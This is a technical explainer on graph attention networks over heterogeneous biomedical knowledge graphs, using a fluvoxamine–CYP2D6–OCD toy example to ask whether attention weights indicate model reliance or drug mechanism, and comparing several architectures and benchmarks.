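# Graph attention on heterogeneous biomedical graphs: how the weights are used and whether they reflect mechanism

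## Biomedical knowledge graphs and two questions about an attention weight

A biomedical knowledge graph is a database of medical facts arranged as a network. Its nodes stand for things such as drugs, proteins and diseases, and its edges record known relationships, such as a drug binding to a protein or a gene being linked to a disease. Researchers train graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models that take a network as input, to find edges missing from the database. One application is drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs.

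A graph attention network is a graph neural network that assigns each edge a learned number, its attention weight. The weight sets how much information from that edge counts when the model computes its prediction. Authors often present the edges with the largest weights as the biological reason for a prediction about a drug. That reading mixes two questions: whether the model relied on the edge, and whether the edge has any part in what the drug does in the body.

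### A drug, its target, an enzyme and a disease

Fluvoxamine is an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). It blocks the serotonin transporter, a protein that carries the signalling molecule serotonin back into nerve cells, and that makes the transporter its target. Another protein, the enzyme CYP2D6, helps to break the drug down. According to *The Role of Pharmacogenetics in Personalizing the Antidepressant and Anxiolytic Therapy*, the same enzyme helps to metabolise paroxetine and fluoxetine, two antidepressants of the same class. With paroxetine added, a toy graph of these facts has six edges:

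| Edge | Type of edge |
|---|---|
| fluvoxamine – serotonin transporter | drug targets protein |
| paroxetine – serotonin transporter | drug targets protein |
| fluvoxamine – CYP2D6 | enzyme breaks down drug |
| paroxetine – CYP2D6 | enzyme breaks down drug |
| serotonin transporter – OCD | protein is associated with disease |
| paroxetine – OCD | drug treats disease |

The edge between fluvoxamine and OCD is missing, and a model would have to predict it.

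An edge type is called a relation. Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, call a graph heterogeneous if it has more than one node type or more than one relation. The toy graph meets both conditions, with three node types and four relations. A meta-path is a sequence of node types and relations that many concrete paths can match. For example, the path from fluvoxamine through the serotonin transporter to OCD matches the meta-path "drug targets protein, protein is associated with disease". So does any other path in the graph from a drug through its target to a disease associated with that target.

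Real graphs are far larger. *A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* (Huang, Chandak and colleagues, 2024) introduces TxGNN, a drug-repurposing model that runs on a medical knowledge graph with 123,527 nodes of 10 types and 8,063,026 edges of 29 types. The edge total probably counts every edge once in each direction. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes PrimeKG, a closely related graph assembled from 20 data sources, which has 4,050,249 edges, or 8,100,498 counted both ways.

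Most of those edges have little to do with how any drug works. In PrimeKG, 37.5% of edges record which proteins are present in which tissues, and another 33% are drug–drug interactions. Links between drugs and proteins make up 0.6%, and indications, which record which drug treats which disease, make up 0.2%.

The choice of relations also limits what an explanation can show. Chandak and colleagues merged separate lists of drug targets, enzymes, carriers and transporters into one drug–protein relation. In a graph built this way, fluvoxamine's edge to its target and its edge to the enzyme CYP2D6 have the same type, and both match the meta-path "drug, protein, disease" if the protein is linked to a disease. A large weight on that meta-path could reflect either edge. *Interactive Visual Explanations for Deep Drug Repurposing* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier graph, from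 an overlapping group of researchers, that kept the four relations separate.

### From edges to a score

A graph neural network represents each node by an embedding, a list of numbers that it adjusts during training. Each layer updates the embeddings through message passing. Li, Huang and Zitnik (2021), in *Graph Representation Learning in Biomedicine*, divide a layer into three operations. The model computes a message for each pair of linked nodes, combines the messages that arrive at each node, and uses the result to update that node's embedding.

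In the first of two layers on the toy graph, fluvoxamine receives messages from the serotonin transporter and CYP2D6. At the same time, the transporter receives messages from both drugs and OCD, and CYP2D6 receives messages from both drugs. In the second layer, fluvoxamine again receives messages only from its two neighbours, but their embeddings have changed. The transporter's message now includes information from OCD and paroxetine, and CYP2D6's message includes information from paroxetine. Two layers therefore bring in information from two edges away, but they also blur it, because the message along the CYP2D6 edge now combines information from the enzyme and the drugs around it.

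Models differ in how they combine the messages. TxGNN's encoder, which uses no attention at this step, averages the messages within each relation, giving every neighbour in that relation equal weight, and then adds the averages. An attention network replaces the equal weights with learned ones, which it computes from the embeddings of the two nodes that each edge connects.

Estimating whether a missing edge should exist is called link prediction. Hu, Bewong and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous graph neural networks for link prediction in biomedical networks*, lay out the usual pipeline: an encoder, which is the message-passing part, turns the graph into embeddings, and a decoder turns a pair of embeddings into a score. A common decoder is DistMult, which TxGNN uses. It holds one list of learned numbers for each relation it has to predict. For a drug embedding d, a disease embedding q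 and a relation list r, it computes

s = d₁r₁q₁ + d₂r₂q₂ + … and then p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)),

where p is the predicted likelihood, between 0 and 1.

Suppose the drug's embedding is (1, 2, −1) and the disease's is (2, 1, 1). If the list for "treats" is (0.5, 1, 1), the products are 1, 2 and −1, so s = 2 and p = 0.88. If the list for "contraindicated" is (−1, 0.5, 1), the same embeddings give s = −2 and p = 0.12.

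The decoder does not take edges as input, so the CYP2D6 edge can affect the score only through the embeddings, which combine its contribution with all their other inputs.

### Why a score is not enough

A drug that a model ranks first still has to go through laboratory tests, animal studies and clinical trials, and nobody can afford those for every candidate. In *Extending the Nested Model for User-Centric XAI*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) worked with domain experts on this problem. They describe how experts need explanations both to judge whether one predicted drug deserves further study and to pick a few drugs from a long list.

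They also describe what an expert would accept as a reason. Ibuprofen treats pain because it inhibits COX, an enzyme the body needs to make prostaglandins, which are important mediators of pain. In a knowledge graph, this becomes a path from ibuprofen through COX and the arachidonic acid pathway to pain. So the researchers wanted explanations in the form of paths.

The number of paths is a problem. Wang and colleagues (2021) reported more than ten thousand for some drug-disease pairs and proposed using attention to find the important ones. They distinguished "model-level" explanations, which show how the model reached a prediction, from "human-level" explanations, which imitate an expert's reasoning about biology. The distinction is sensible, but their tool used attention for both. It drew the weights as edge thickness in one view, and they recommended attention for picking out meaningful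 paths in the other.

A screenshot of that tool shows fluvoxamine with the number 8.56 beside its neighbour KCNH2, the gene for a potassium channel in the heart, and 5.77 beside CYP2D6. These are probably raw or rescaled scores, since normalised attention weights cannot exceed one. A pharmacologist might reasonably ask what either gene has to do with treating a psychiatric disorder.

*Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, a 2026 critical review, says that technical outputs such as attention weights should not be the only explanation. It calls for explanations that show how the drug acts on relevant targets, and how those interactions connect to pathways, disease phenotypes and possible safety signals.

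### Three claims about one weight

Suppose a trained attention model predicts that fluvoxamine treats OCD and gives a large weight to the edge between fluvoxamine and CYP2D6. Calling that edge important could mean three things.

The weakest claim is that the model used the weight in its computation. This is true by construction, because the model multiplied the enzyme's message by the weight. It holds for every edge in every attention network, whatever the prediction.

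A stronger claim is that the prediction depends on the edge. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model's output depends on. Jiang and colleagues likewise say that an explanation should be compact and "faithful to f", where f is the trained model. Faithfulness does not require the model to be right about the biology, so a faithful explanation of a model that learned false associations would describe those associations.

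The strongest claim is that the edge belongs to the mechanism, the causal chain in the body by which the drug produces its effect. Curators of drug databases have working definitions for this. *Drug and Clinical Candidate Drug Data in ChEMBL* defines a therapeutic target as the target responsible for a drug's effect on a disease. Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023) present *DrugMechDB*, a hand-curated database that records mechanisms as paths, with the steps in causal order, and omits information that adds little to an understanding of the drug's action.

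A model can use an edge's attention weight to compute a prediction even when the prediction does not depend on that edge. Suppose the model gives fluvoxamine's edge to CYP2D6 a weight of 0.6 and its edge to the serotonin transporter a weight of 0.4, and the messages from the two proteins are nearly identical, which can happen because both proteins have edges to the same antidepressants. If we delete the CYP2D6 edge, the transporter's weight rises to 1 because the weights must sum to one. The total message reaching fluvoxamine and the resulting score hardly change, even though the deleted edge had the larger weight.

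The prediction can also depend on an edge that is not part of the mechanism. In a different trained model, deleting the CYP2D6 edge might make the score drop sharply. This could happen because CYP2D6 also breaks down paroxetine and fluoxetine, and drugs of their class treat several psychiatric conditions, including OCD. A drug that shares an enzyme with them is more likely to treat OCD than a drug picked at random, and a model that has learned this pattern relies on the edge.

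Such signals are common because metabolising enzymes connect to so many drugs. In *Integrating multi-type features and knowledge graph for graded prediction*, a paper on predicting drug-induced liver injury, 45 of the 100 drugs that the model predicted best were linked to the enzyme CYP3A4 and 26 to CYP2D6.

The curated mechanism includes neither CYP2D6 nor KCNH2. In Su Lab's *Path ID* record for fluvoxamine and OCD, which is part of DrugMechDB, the path starts with the drug lowering the activity of the serotonin transporter. It continues through serotonin uptake, the gap between nerve cells and serotonin signalling, and ends at the disease. The record lists the transporter as "negatively" regulating serotonin uptake, which appears to be a mistake, since the transporter carries out uptake. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues themselves advise users to check individual records critically.

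CYP2D6 affects how much fluvoxamine is in a patient's blood and for how long. *Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitor Pharmacokinetics During Pregnancy* cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies that found significant relationships between a person's CYP2D6 and CYP2C19 status and their exposure to several antidepressants, including fluvoxamine. But this does not explain why a drug that blocks the serotonin transporter should relieve OCD, since the same enzyme also clears drugs with other actions. An edge to CYP2D6 would therefore be sensible to show a doctor who is choosing a dose, but it would mislead a biologist who wants to know why the drug works.

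The reverse case is harder to notice. A model might give a large weight to the serotonin transporter while its score depends almost entirely on CYP2D6. An expert would recognise the textbook mechanism in the highlighted edge and approve. The explanation would still be unfaithful, even though the edge is part of the mechanism, so the expert's approval gives no reason to trust the model on a drug whose mechanism is not yet known.

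### How researchers measure these things

Two common measures assess only how accurate the predictions are. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen true pair above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds for accepting a prediction. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that are true, and recall is the share of true pairs that the model accepts. A model that guesses has an AUPRC roughly equal to the proportion of true pairs in the test set, so the same value can be poor on one test and excellent on another. PrimeKG has 7,957 drugs and 17,080 diseases, or about 136 million possible pairs. Only 9,388 of these, about one in 14,500, are recorded indications.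 Researchers usually test on a much smaller sample of false pairs, and the number they include affects the AUPRC. A model can score high on either measure even if its attention weights explain nothing.

Researchers compare two sets of importance numbers using correlation, which runs from −1 through 0 (no relationship) to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line, while rank correlation measures only how well their orderings agree. Jiang and colleagues use rank correlation to compare a model's weights for whole meta-paths with separately computed scores for how much each meta-path contributed. Rank correlation can take only a few values when there are few items. With three meta-paths and no ties, the usual version (Spearman's) can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1.

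Deletion and insertion tests assess faithfulness directly. Huang and colleagues define deletion as the model's performance after removing the top K% of edges by explanation weight, and insertion as its performance with only those edges. If the explanation is faithful, performance should drop sharply under deletion and remain mostly intact under insertion.

Removing edges in groups matters because edges can be redundant. In the toy graph, information about paroxetine reaches fluvoxamine through both the transporter and CYP2D6, so deleting either edge alone may change little even when deleting both changes a lot. The result also needs a baseline, because removing any large set of edges does some damage. Jiang and colleagues compare against random selections of edges matched by type, which is sensible because one relation can hold a third of all edges and another a fraction of a percent.

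Stability is the agreement between explanation weights before and after small random changes to the graph, which Huang and colleagues measure with Pearson correlation. An explanation that changes completely when a few unrelated edges are removed is hard to take seriously, but stability is easy to achieve. If proteins were ranked by their number of neighbours, removing a few edges would barely change the ranking, yet CYP3A4 would be near the top for every disease.

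## How attention is computed over typed edges

The original graph attention ignored node and edge types. Later models use types to compute messages or attention scores, or to put extra weights on whole relations and meta-paths. They also differ in which edges they normalize together, so two models can compute identical scores for a drug's edges and still rank those edges differently.

### The original graph attention layer

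*Graph Attention Networks* (Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues, 2017) introduced the graph attention layer, usually abbreviated to GAT. The layer computes a new embedding for a node from the node's current embedding hᵢ and its neighbours' embeddings hⱼ.

The layer first multiplies every embedding by the same learned matrix W. The result, Whⱼ, is the message that neighbour j sends. The layer then computes an attention score for each edge:

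eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ])

The sign ‖ joins two lists end to end, and a is a learned list as long as the joined list. The dot product multiplies a and the joined list entry by entry and adds the results. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and, in this case, multiplies negative numbers by 0.2.

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all neighbours of node i and over node i itself, so these weights sum to 1. Finally, the layer multiplies each message by its weight, adds the messages up and applies a nonlinear function σ:

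hᵢ′ = σ(Σⱼ αᵢⱼWhⱼ)

Suppose the transformed embeddings are (1, 0) for fluvoxamine, (1, 1) for the serotonin transporter and (0, 1) for CYP2D6, and a is (0.5, 0, 1, 0.5). The edge from the transporter scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2, the edge from CYP2D6 scores 1, and fluvoxamine's self-edge scores 1.5. Softmax gives weights of 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307, and the weighted sum of the messages is (0.814, 0.693). Almost a third of the weight goes to the self-edge, which is not in the database.

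Each edge in the database gets two attention weights, one for each direction. When fluvoxamine receives messages, the weight on CYP2D6 is normalized together with the weights on the transporter and on fluvoxamine itself, whereas when CYP2D6 receives messages, the weight on fluvoxamine is normalized together with those on paroxetine and on CYP2D6 itself. The two weights will usually differ, so a figure that shows a single number for the edge between the drug and the enzyme has to use one of them or combine them.

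Most models also run several copies of the calculation in parallel, called heads, each with its own W and a. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end, or averages them if it is the last layer. Veličković and colleagues found that using several heads made training more stable. With eight heads and two layers, each edge in the database has 32 weights.

"Graph Attention Networks" suggested that analysing the weights might make the model easier to interpret, as it had in machine translation. But its experiments used citation networks and protein interaction networks, where all nodes and edges have the same type. In a biomedical graph, GAT would use the same weight matrix for drugs, proteins and diseases. It would also give a protein the same score whether it was the drug's target or the enzyme that breaks the drug down, because the score depends only on the embeddings of the two nodes.

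### Separate matrices for each relation

The most direct remedy is to give every relation r its own matrix Wᵣ, as Busbridge, Sherburn and colleagues (2019) did in *Relational Graph Attention Networks*. A protein then sends one message along a "targets" edge and a different message along an "enzyme" edge. For each edge, the model computes a query q from the receiving node's transformed embedding and a key k from the neighbour's. The score is

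e = LeakyReLU(q + k) or e = q · k,

depending on the version. In the additive version q and k are single numbers, and in the other they are lists. The matrices that produce them also belong to the relation.

Giving each relation and head its own matrix W requires many parameters. A layer with four heads and the 29 relations in TxGNN's graph would need 116 such matrices. Busbridge and colleagues therefore also tried building the matrices from a smaller set that all relations share.

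They tested softmax normalised over all of a node's neighbours together and softmax normalised separately within each relation. For example, a drug might have two "target" edges, with scores of 2 and 1, and three "enzyme" edges that score 1 each. The exponentials are about 7.39 for a score of 2 and 2.72 for a score of 1.

With a joint softmax, the denominator is 7.39 + 4 × 2.72 = 18.26. With separate softmaxes, the denominators are 7.39 + 2.72 = 10.11 for the targets and 3 × 2.72 = 8.15 for the enzymes. The last column below shows the weights in a relational graph convolutional network (R-GCN), which averages within each relation instead of using attention.

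| Edge | Score | Joint softmax | Separate softmaxes | R-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first target | 2 | 0.405 | 0.731 | 0.500 |
| second target | 1 | 0.149 | 0.269 | 0.500 |
| each enzyme | 1 | 0.149 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The second target and the enzymes have equal scores, so a joint softmax gives them equal weights. Separate softmaxes give each enzyme edge more weight than the second target's edge, because the enzyme edges split a total weight of 1 among themselves, while the second target's edge splits its total with a higher-scoring edge.

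The number of edges also affects the weights, even when the scores stay the same. If the drug had 30 enzyme edges instead of three, all still scoring 1, separate softmaxes would give each of them 0.033 and leave the targets' weights unchanged. The second target would have a larger weight than any enzyme. With a joint softmax, the first target's weight would fall from 0.405 to 0.081, and the enzymes together would receive 89% of the total weight.

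Busbridge and colleagues describe the choice between separate and joint softmaxes as an assumption about relations. Separate softmaxes give every relation a total weight of 1 at each node that has it, so the attention weights cannot give targets more total weight than enzymes for one drug and less for another. A joint softmax allows this. In the example, the two targets receive 55% of the weight when there are three enzymes and 11% when there are 30.

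Both versions are called R-GAT, so a reader cannot tell from the name alone how to compare two weights. Both performed worse than expected in the original tests on two node-classification datasets and a set of molecules labelled for toxicity, although some configurations brought marginal gains on the molecules.

### A relation embedding inside the score

*Are we really making much progress?* (2021) took a more sceptical line on all this machinery. It compared published models for heterogeneous graphs with plain GAT and found that most datasets did not need meta-paths. It then proposed Simple-HGN, which keeps GAT's single matrix W and adds the relation to the score. In the notation used above, its formula, as Hu and colleagues give it in their 2025 benchmark, is

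eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ ‖ Utᵣ]),

where tᵣ is a learned embedding of the relation and U is another learned matrix. The softmax is joint, over all neighbours of the node. Simple-HGN also adds residual connections, which carry a layer's input forward to its output, and rescales the output embeddings to a standard length.

The relation contributes the same amount to the dot product for every edge of its type, so before LeakyReLU it just adds a constant to the score. If it added 0.5 more to "enzyme" edges than to "target" edges, the enzymes in the example would score 1.5 each. The joint softmax would give 0.314 to the first target, 0.115 to the second and 0.190 to each enzyme. The softmax still assigns a weight to each edge, but the added constant is the same for every drug in the graph.

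Sun, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *GPCR-GO*, add one more number. Their model predicts the functions of G protein-coupled receptors, a family of membrane proteins that makes up about a third of all drug targets. The graph links proteins to terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do. It has four relations: known annotations, physical interactions between proteins, similarity of protein structure, and the hierarchy of the terms. The score is

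eᵢⱼ = γᵣ · LeakyReLU(a · [Whᵢ ‖ Whⱼ ‖ tᵣ]),

where γᵣ is a single learned number for the relation. The softmax is again joint.

Because γ multiplies a score instead of adding to it, a γ of 2 turns a score of 1 into 2 but leaves a score of 0 unchanged. This spreads the scores within a relation further apart as well as raising the positive ones. The γ values are not attention weights, because they do not have to sum to 1 across the four relations.

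*GPCR-GO* mainly measures accuracy by the F-score, which combines precision and recall, at the threshold that maximizes it. For biological processes, the model scored 0.514, against 0.475 for the best of nine competing methods. Sun and colleagues then removed four components one at a time. Removing hard negative mining, which picks difficult false examples for training, caused the largest drop, to 0.388. They did not test the model without attention or with γ fixed at the same value for all relations, so it is hard to know how much attention or the relation-specific γ contributes.

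### Queries and keys for each node type

The idea of a learned multiplier for each relation is older than GPCR-GO. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Graph Transformer*, used one in their model, HGT, which adapts the attention mechanism of the Transformer, the architecture behind large language models. HGT computes the key kⱼ with a matrix that depends on the neighbour's node type, and the query qᵢ with a matrix that depends on the receiving node's type. The score for one head is

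eᵢⱼ = (kⱼAᵣqᵢ) · μ / √d.

Aᵣ is a matrix for the relation, and dividing by the square root of d, a vector length, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The multiplier μ has one value for each combination of sender type, relation and receiver type. Hu, Dong and colleagues describe it as the general significance of that combination. The softmax runs over all neighbours of the receiving node, separately for each head, so each edge gets its own weight, whereas the μ for a given combination is the same across the whole dataset.

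HGT also adapts the message by passing the neighbour's embedding through a matrix for its node type and then through a second matrix for the relation. A relation can therefore change both a message's weight and its content, whereas in Simple-HGN it changes only the weight. The original HGT paper describes the general scheme, and *What Carries Architectural Signal?* (2026), which applies HGT to graphs of software files, describes the individual steps.

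Splitting the matrices this way lets relations share parameters. For example, "drug targets protein" and "enzyme breaks down drug" both connect a drug to a protein. In HGT they use the same queries and keys for those node types and differ only in the relation matrices and μ. Hu, Dong and colleagues argue that this helps when a relation has too few edges to learn a full set of matrices. This matters in biomedicine, where the relation of most interest can be among the rarest, as indications are in PrimeKG.

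HGT was built for very large graphs, such as an academic network with 179 million nodes and 2 billion edges, and it trains on samples that contain roughly similar numbers of nodes of each type. During training, the softmax runs only over the neighbours in the sample. If the sample contained both targets from the example but only one of the three enzymes, the first target's weight would be 0.576 instead of 0.405. Anyone reporting an HGT weight therefore needs to know whether it was computed over a sample or the full neighbourhood.

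HGT takes single edges as input and does not need meta-paths specified in advance. Hu, Dong and colleagues argue that it still learns "soft" meta-paths, because its stacked layers pass information along sequences of edges. HGT does not compute a weight for a whole sequence, so an analyst who wants one has to construct it from the weights in different layers.

### Attention inside and across meta-paths

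*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) presents HAN, a model that requires the user to supply a list of meta-paths. HAN applies attention first within each meta-path and then across them. Jiang and colleagues treat this as the general pattern for meta-path models.

HAN first replaces the graph with a set of simpler graphs, one for each meta-path. Each one connects any two nodes joined by a path that matches its meta-path. In the toy graph, under the meta-path from drug to target to drug, fluvoxamine's neighbours are paroxetine, through the serotonin transporter, and fluvoxamine itself. Under the meta-path from drug to enzyme to drug, its neighbours are the same two drugs, through CYP2D6.

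Inside a meta-path m, the calculation is close to GAT's:

eᵢⱼ = σ(aₘ · [Phᵢ ‖ Phⱼ])

P is a matrix for the node type, and aₘ is a learned vector for the meta-path. The softmax runs over the node's neighbours under that meta-path, including the node itself. Each weight applies to the pair of nodes at the ends of a path. The formula does not include the protein in the middle, so HAN cannot weight the edge between fluvoxamine and CYP2D6 or distinguish two paths that connect the same pair of drugs.

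The weighted sum gives node i one embedding zᵢₘ for each meta-path. HAN then computes an importance for the meta-path as an average over all nodes:

wₘ = average over i of q · tanh(Bzᵢₘ + b)

Here q, B and b are learned and common to all meta-paths, and tanh is a function that squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. A second softmax, this time over the meta-paths, gives the meta-path attention:

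βₘ = exp(wₘ) / Σₙ exp(wₙ)

The final embedding of node i is the sum of its embeddings zᵢₘ, each multiplied by βₘ.

HAN averages each meta-path's score over all nodes, so every node gets the same meta-path weights. Suppose the dataset contains two drugs. The first has a score of 2 for sharing targets and 0 for sharing enzymes, and the second has 0 and 1. The averages are 1 and 0.5, which give weights of 0.62 and 0.38. HAN uses these weights for both drugs, although the second drug's own scores would have given 0.27 and 0.73. A meta-path weight from HAN therefore describes the whole dataset, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the reason for one drug's prediction.

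The weights also depend on which meta-paths the user lists. If the user listed only the target meta-path, its weight would be 1 regardless of the data.

Other models don't average over the dataset. *Hierarchical Attention Models for Multi-Relational Graphs* (2024) describes a model that applies attention within each relation, then across relations, and gives every node its own relation weights. The model computes a query and a key from each of the node's relation-specific embeddings and compares every query with every key. The softmax runs over the relations present at that node. A drug with four relations has 16 weights, in four groups that each sum to 1. These weights can describe a single drug, but there are more of them to interpret, and each belongs to a pair of relations.

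### A separate weight for each relation

GATher is a biomedical model that also works in two stages, but its second stage is not a softmax. Narganes-Carlon, Myatt and colleagues (2024), in *GATher*, use it to predict which genes are worth targeting for which diseases, on a graph with 4,456,990 directed edges. The first stage, a layer named GATv3, runs separately on each relation. Its score is

eᵢⱼ = cᵣ · (Sᵣhᵢ ∗ Tᵣhⱼ) / √d.

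The matrices Sᵣ and Tᵣ transform the two ends of the edge, ∗ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of the results, and cᵣ is a learned vector for the relation. The softmax is taken over the node itself and its neighbours within that relation, so edge weights from different relations have the same problem as in the example with separate softmaxes.

The second stage gives each relation a weight of its own:

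ρᵣ = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − Σ|cᵣ|))

The sum is over the absolute values of the entries in cᵣ. Narganes-Carlon and colleagues describe this weighting as attention across relations, but raising one relation's weight does not lower the others, so several can be close to 1 at the same time. The formula uses no node embeddings, so ρᵣ is the same for every gene and every disease. The printed update equation omits ρᵣ, but presumably the model multiplies each relation's output by ρᵣ before adding the outputs.

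The formula does not quite match Narganes-Carlon and colleagues' statement that every relation starts with a weight near zero because the entries of cᵣ start near zero. If the absolute values of those entries sum to 0.01, the weight ρᵣ is already 0.27. It can be lower only when every entry is exactly zero, in which case the model sets it to 0. The list cᵣ also determines the scores of individual edges, so larger entries tend to spread those scores further apart and raise ρᵣ at the same time.

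A pattern in GAT's weights motivated this second stage. In a standard software implementation, relations with more edges had lower average attention weights (p = 2.37 × 10⁻⁶). Narganes-Carlon and colleagues rightly attribute this to softmax. It makes a set of n weights sum to 1, so their average is 1/n whatever the scores are. In the earlier example with separate softmaxes, target edges average 0.5 and enzyme edges 0.333. Such an average depends only on how many neighbours the nodes have, so it would be the same in an untrained model. The ρᵣ values instead rose slightly with the number of edges, though the trend was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

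GATher predicted more accurately than GAT, HGT and GATv2, a revision of GAT with separate matrices for the two ends of an edge. The advantage held across 64 seeds. However, the hyperparameter search covered 576 configurations of GATv3 and only 288 of each other model, and every model compared used attention.

The models divide up their weights as follows:

| Model | Weights that sum to 1 | Learned numbers common to the whole dataset |
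|---|---|---|
| GAT | all neighbours of a node, plus the node itself | no relation-specific ones |
| R-GAT, joint | all neighbours of a node | matrices for each relation |
| R-GAT, separate | neighbours within one relation | matrices for each relation |
| Simple-HGN | all neighbours of a node | an embedding for each relation |
| GPCR-GO | all neighbours of a node | an embedding and a multiplier for each relation |
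| HGT | all neighbours of a node, for each head | matrices for node types and relations, and a multiplier for each type combination |
| HAN | neighbours under one meta-path; separately, all meta-paths | the meta-path weights themselves |
| GATher | neighbours within one relation, plus the node itself | a weight between 0 and 1 for each relation |

### Accuracy with and without attention

If models with attention predicted missing links much better than models without it, that would at least suggest the learned weights carry useful information. The 2025 benchmark by Hu and colleagues is the broadest test of this on biomedical graphs. It compares nine general-purpose networks on eight datasets, which cover drug-disease, drug-target, drug-drug and protein-protein links. Two of the nine, R-GCN and CompGCN, have no attention. CompGCN learns embeddings for relations and combines them with the embeddings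 of neighbours.

The table below gives the AUROC on two of the datasets and the average over all eight, calculated from the published values. NeoDTI-Net tests drug–target prediction, and CTD-DDA tests drug–disease prediction.

| Model | Attention over | NeoDTI-Net | CTD-DDA | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple-HGN | edges | 0.910 | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| ie-HGCN | types of neighbour | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
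| HGT | edges | 0.917 | 0.936 | 0.931 |
| CompGCN | none | 0.914 | 0.903 | 0.929 |
| R-GAT | edges | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.920 |
| R-GCN | none | 0.921 | 0.892 | 0.905 |
| HAN | node pairs and meta-paths | 0.956 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| HetSANN | edges | 0.859 | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| HPN | meta-paths | 0.934 | 0.843 | 0.836 |

Simple-HGN had the highest AUROC on seven of the eight datasets, and ie-HGCN won on NeoDTI-Net. Hu and colleagues conclude that networks with attention are generally superior. The best ones were, but CompGCN, which has no attention, beat four of the seven attention models on average and came within 0.002 of HGT. HAN did worse than plain R-GCN on seven of the eight datasets.

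R-GCN and R-GAT are the closest to a matched pair, because R-GAT was designed as R-GCN with attention added. R-GAT scored higher on seven of the eight datasets, and its average gain across all eight was about 0.015. Its two largest gains, 0.049 and 0.031, came on datasets with only one relation. With one relation, a joint softmax and separate softmaxes are identical, so these gains cannot come from weighing relations against each other.

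The benchmark also recommends networks without attention for simple graphs such as CTD-DDA and networks with attention for complex graphs such as NeoDTI-Net, but its results do not support this well. On CTD-DDA, the three best of the nine networks all use attention. On NeoDTI-Net, R-GCN, which has no attention, beat three networks that do: R-GAT, HGT and Simple-HGN.

The cause of these differences is uncertain. Simple-HGN differs from R-GCN in its residual connections and rescaled embeddings as well as in its attention. The recommended layer sizes also differ, with 256 units for Simple-HGN and HGT but 64 for R-GCN, R-GAT and CompGCN. The main results include only one value per model and dataset, with no spread over seeds, so a gap of 0.002 can't be interpreted.

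Two older embedding methods outside the nine networks, Struc2Vec and LINE, both reached an AUROC of 0.965 on CTD-DDA without using message passing, ahead of Simple-HGN's 0.947. On the protein interaction dataset STRING-PPI, Simple-HGN reached 0.972, against 0.926 for the strongest specialised method. How much attention seems to help depends heavily on the dataset and on the methods it is compared with.

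Results on other kinds of graph are similarly mixed. *Are we really making much progress?* (2021) reported that Simple-HGN consistently beat earlier heterogeneous networks on 11 datasets. *Are Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks Truly Effective for Node Classification?* (2025) retested the models under a common protocol and found no consistent advantage over R-GCN. On Freebase, a general knowledge graph, R-GCN scored 48.20 and Simple-HGN 47.72 on macro-F1, the F-score averaged over classes. On the film database IMDB, Simple-HGN led by 63.53 to 63.45.

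A cleaner test is to replace a model's learned weights with equal ones, keep everything else the same, and retrain it. Wang, Ji and colleagues did this for HAN's meta-path weights on two graphs of academic papers and one of films. Classification was better with the learned weights in 21 of 24 comparisons, though never by more than three percentage points, and better with equal weights in the other three.

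## What the formulas allow a weight to mean

Comparing accuracies does not show what a particular weight means. But a reader can rule out some interpretations before anyone trains a model, because they contradict how the model computes the weight.

### Weights that have to sum to one

If a disease has only one neighbour, a protein, and the model has no self-edges, the protein's softmax weight is

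exp(e) / exp(e) = 1,

whether the score e is 5 or −5. Now take a drug with 200 neighbours, one of which scores 3 while the rest score 0. The high-scoring neighbour gets 20.1 / (20.1 + 199) = 0.092. A figure that draws only the heaviest edges in the graph would include the disease's edge and omit the drug's, although only the drug's edge outscored anything.

Self-edges reduce this problem by making the lone protein's weight depend on its score. In GAT, if the disease's self-edge scores 0, the protein gets a weight of 0.88 when its score is 2 and 0.12 when its score is −2.

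Veličković and colleagues normalized the scores to make them "easily comparable across different nodes". The weights are comparable as shares of what each node receives, but a share of 0.1 is low among two neighbours and high among 200. In *LaGAT*, a paper on drug–drug interactions, Hong, Luo and colleagues (2022) put the number of neighbours per drug at about 100–300 in their DrugBank graph and 10–100 in their KEGG graph, so the average weight around a drug would be 0.003–0.01 in the first and 0.01–0.1 in the second.

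Multiplying each weight by the number of neighbours corrects for the size of the group. The result is 18 for the drug's top edge, meaning 18 times the average weight in its group, and exactly 1 for the disease's only edge. A lone neighbour's weight still carries no information, because there are no other neighbours to compare it with.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the same weights as scores of −8 and −9, so a drug whose neighbours are all useless still has weights that sum to 1. A model with self-edges could in principle put nearly all the weight on the node itself. In one test of whether GATs learn to do this, *GATE* (Mustafa and Burkholz, 2024) used random graphs of 1,000 nodes in which each node's own features were enough to determine its label, so the ideal self-weight was 1. The GATs still mixed in neighbours' features. Mustafa and Burkholz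 trace this to training, which rarely reaches the large attention parameters needed to switch off the neighbours. Their fix gives self-edges a separate attention vector. In a GAT without this fix, a sizeable weight on a neighbour may only mean that training failed to remove it.

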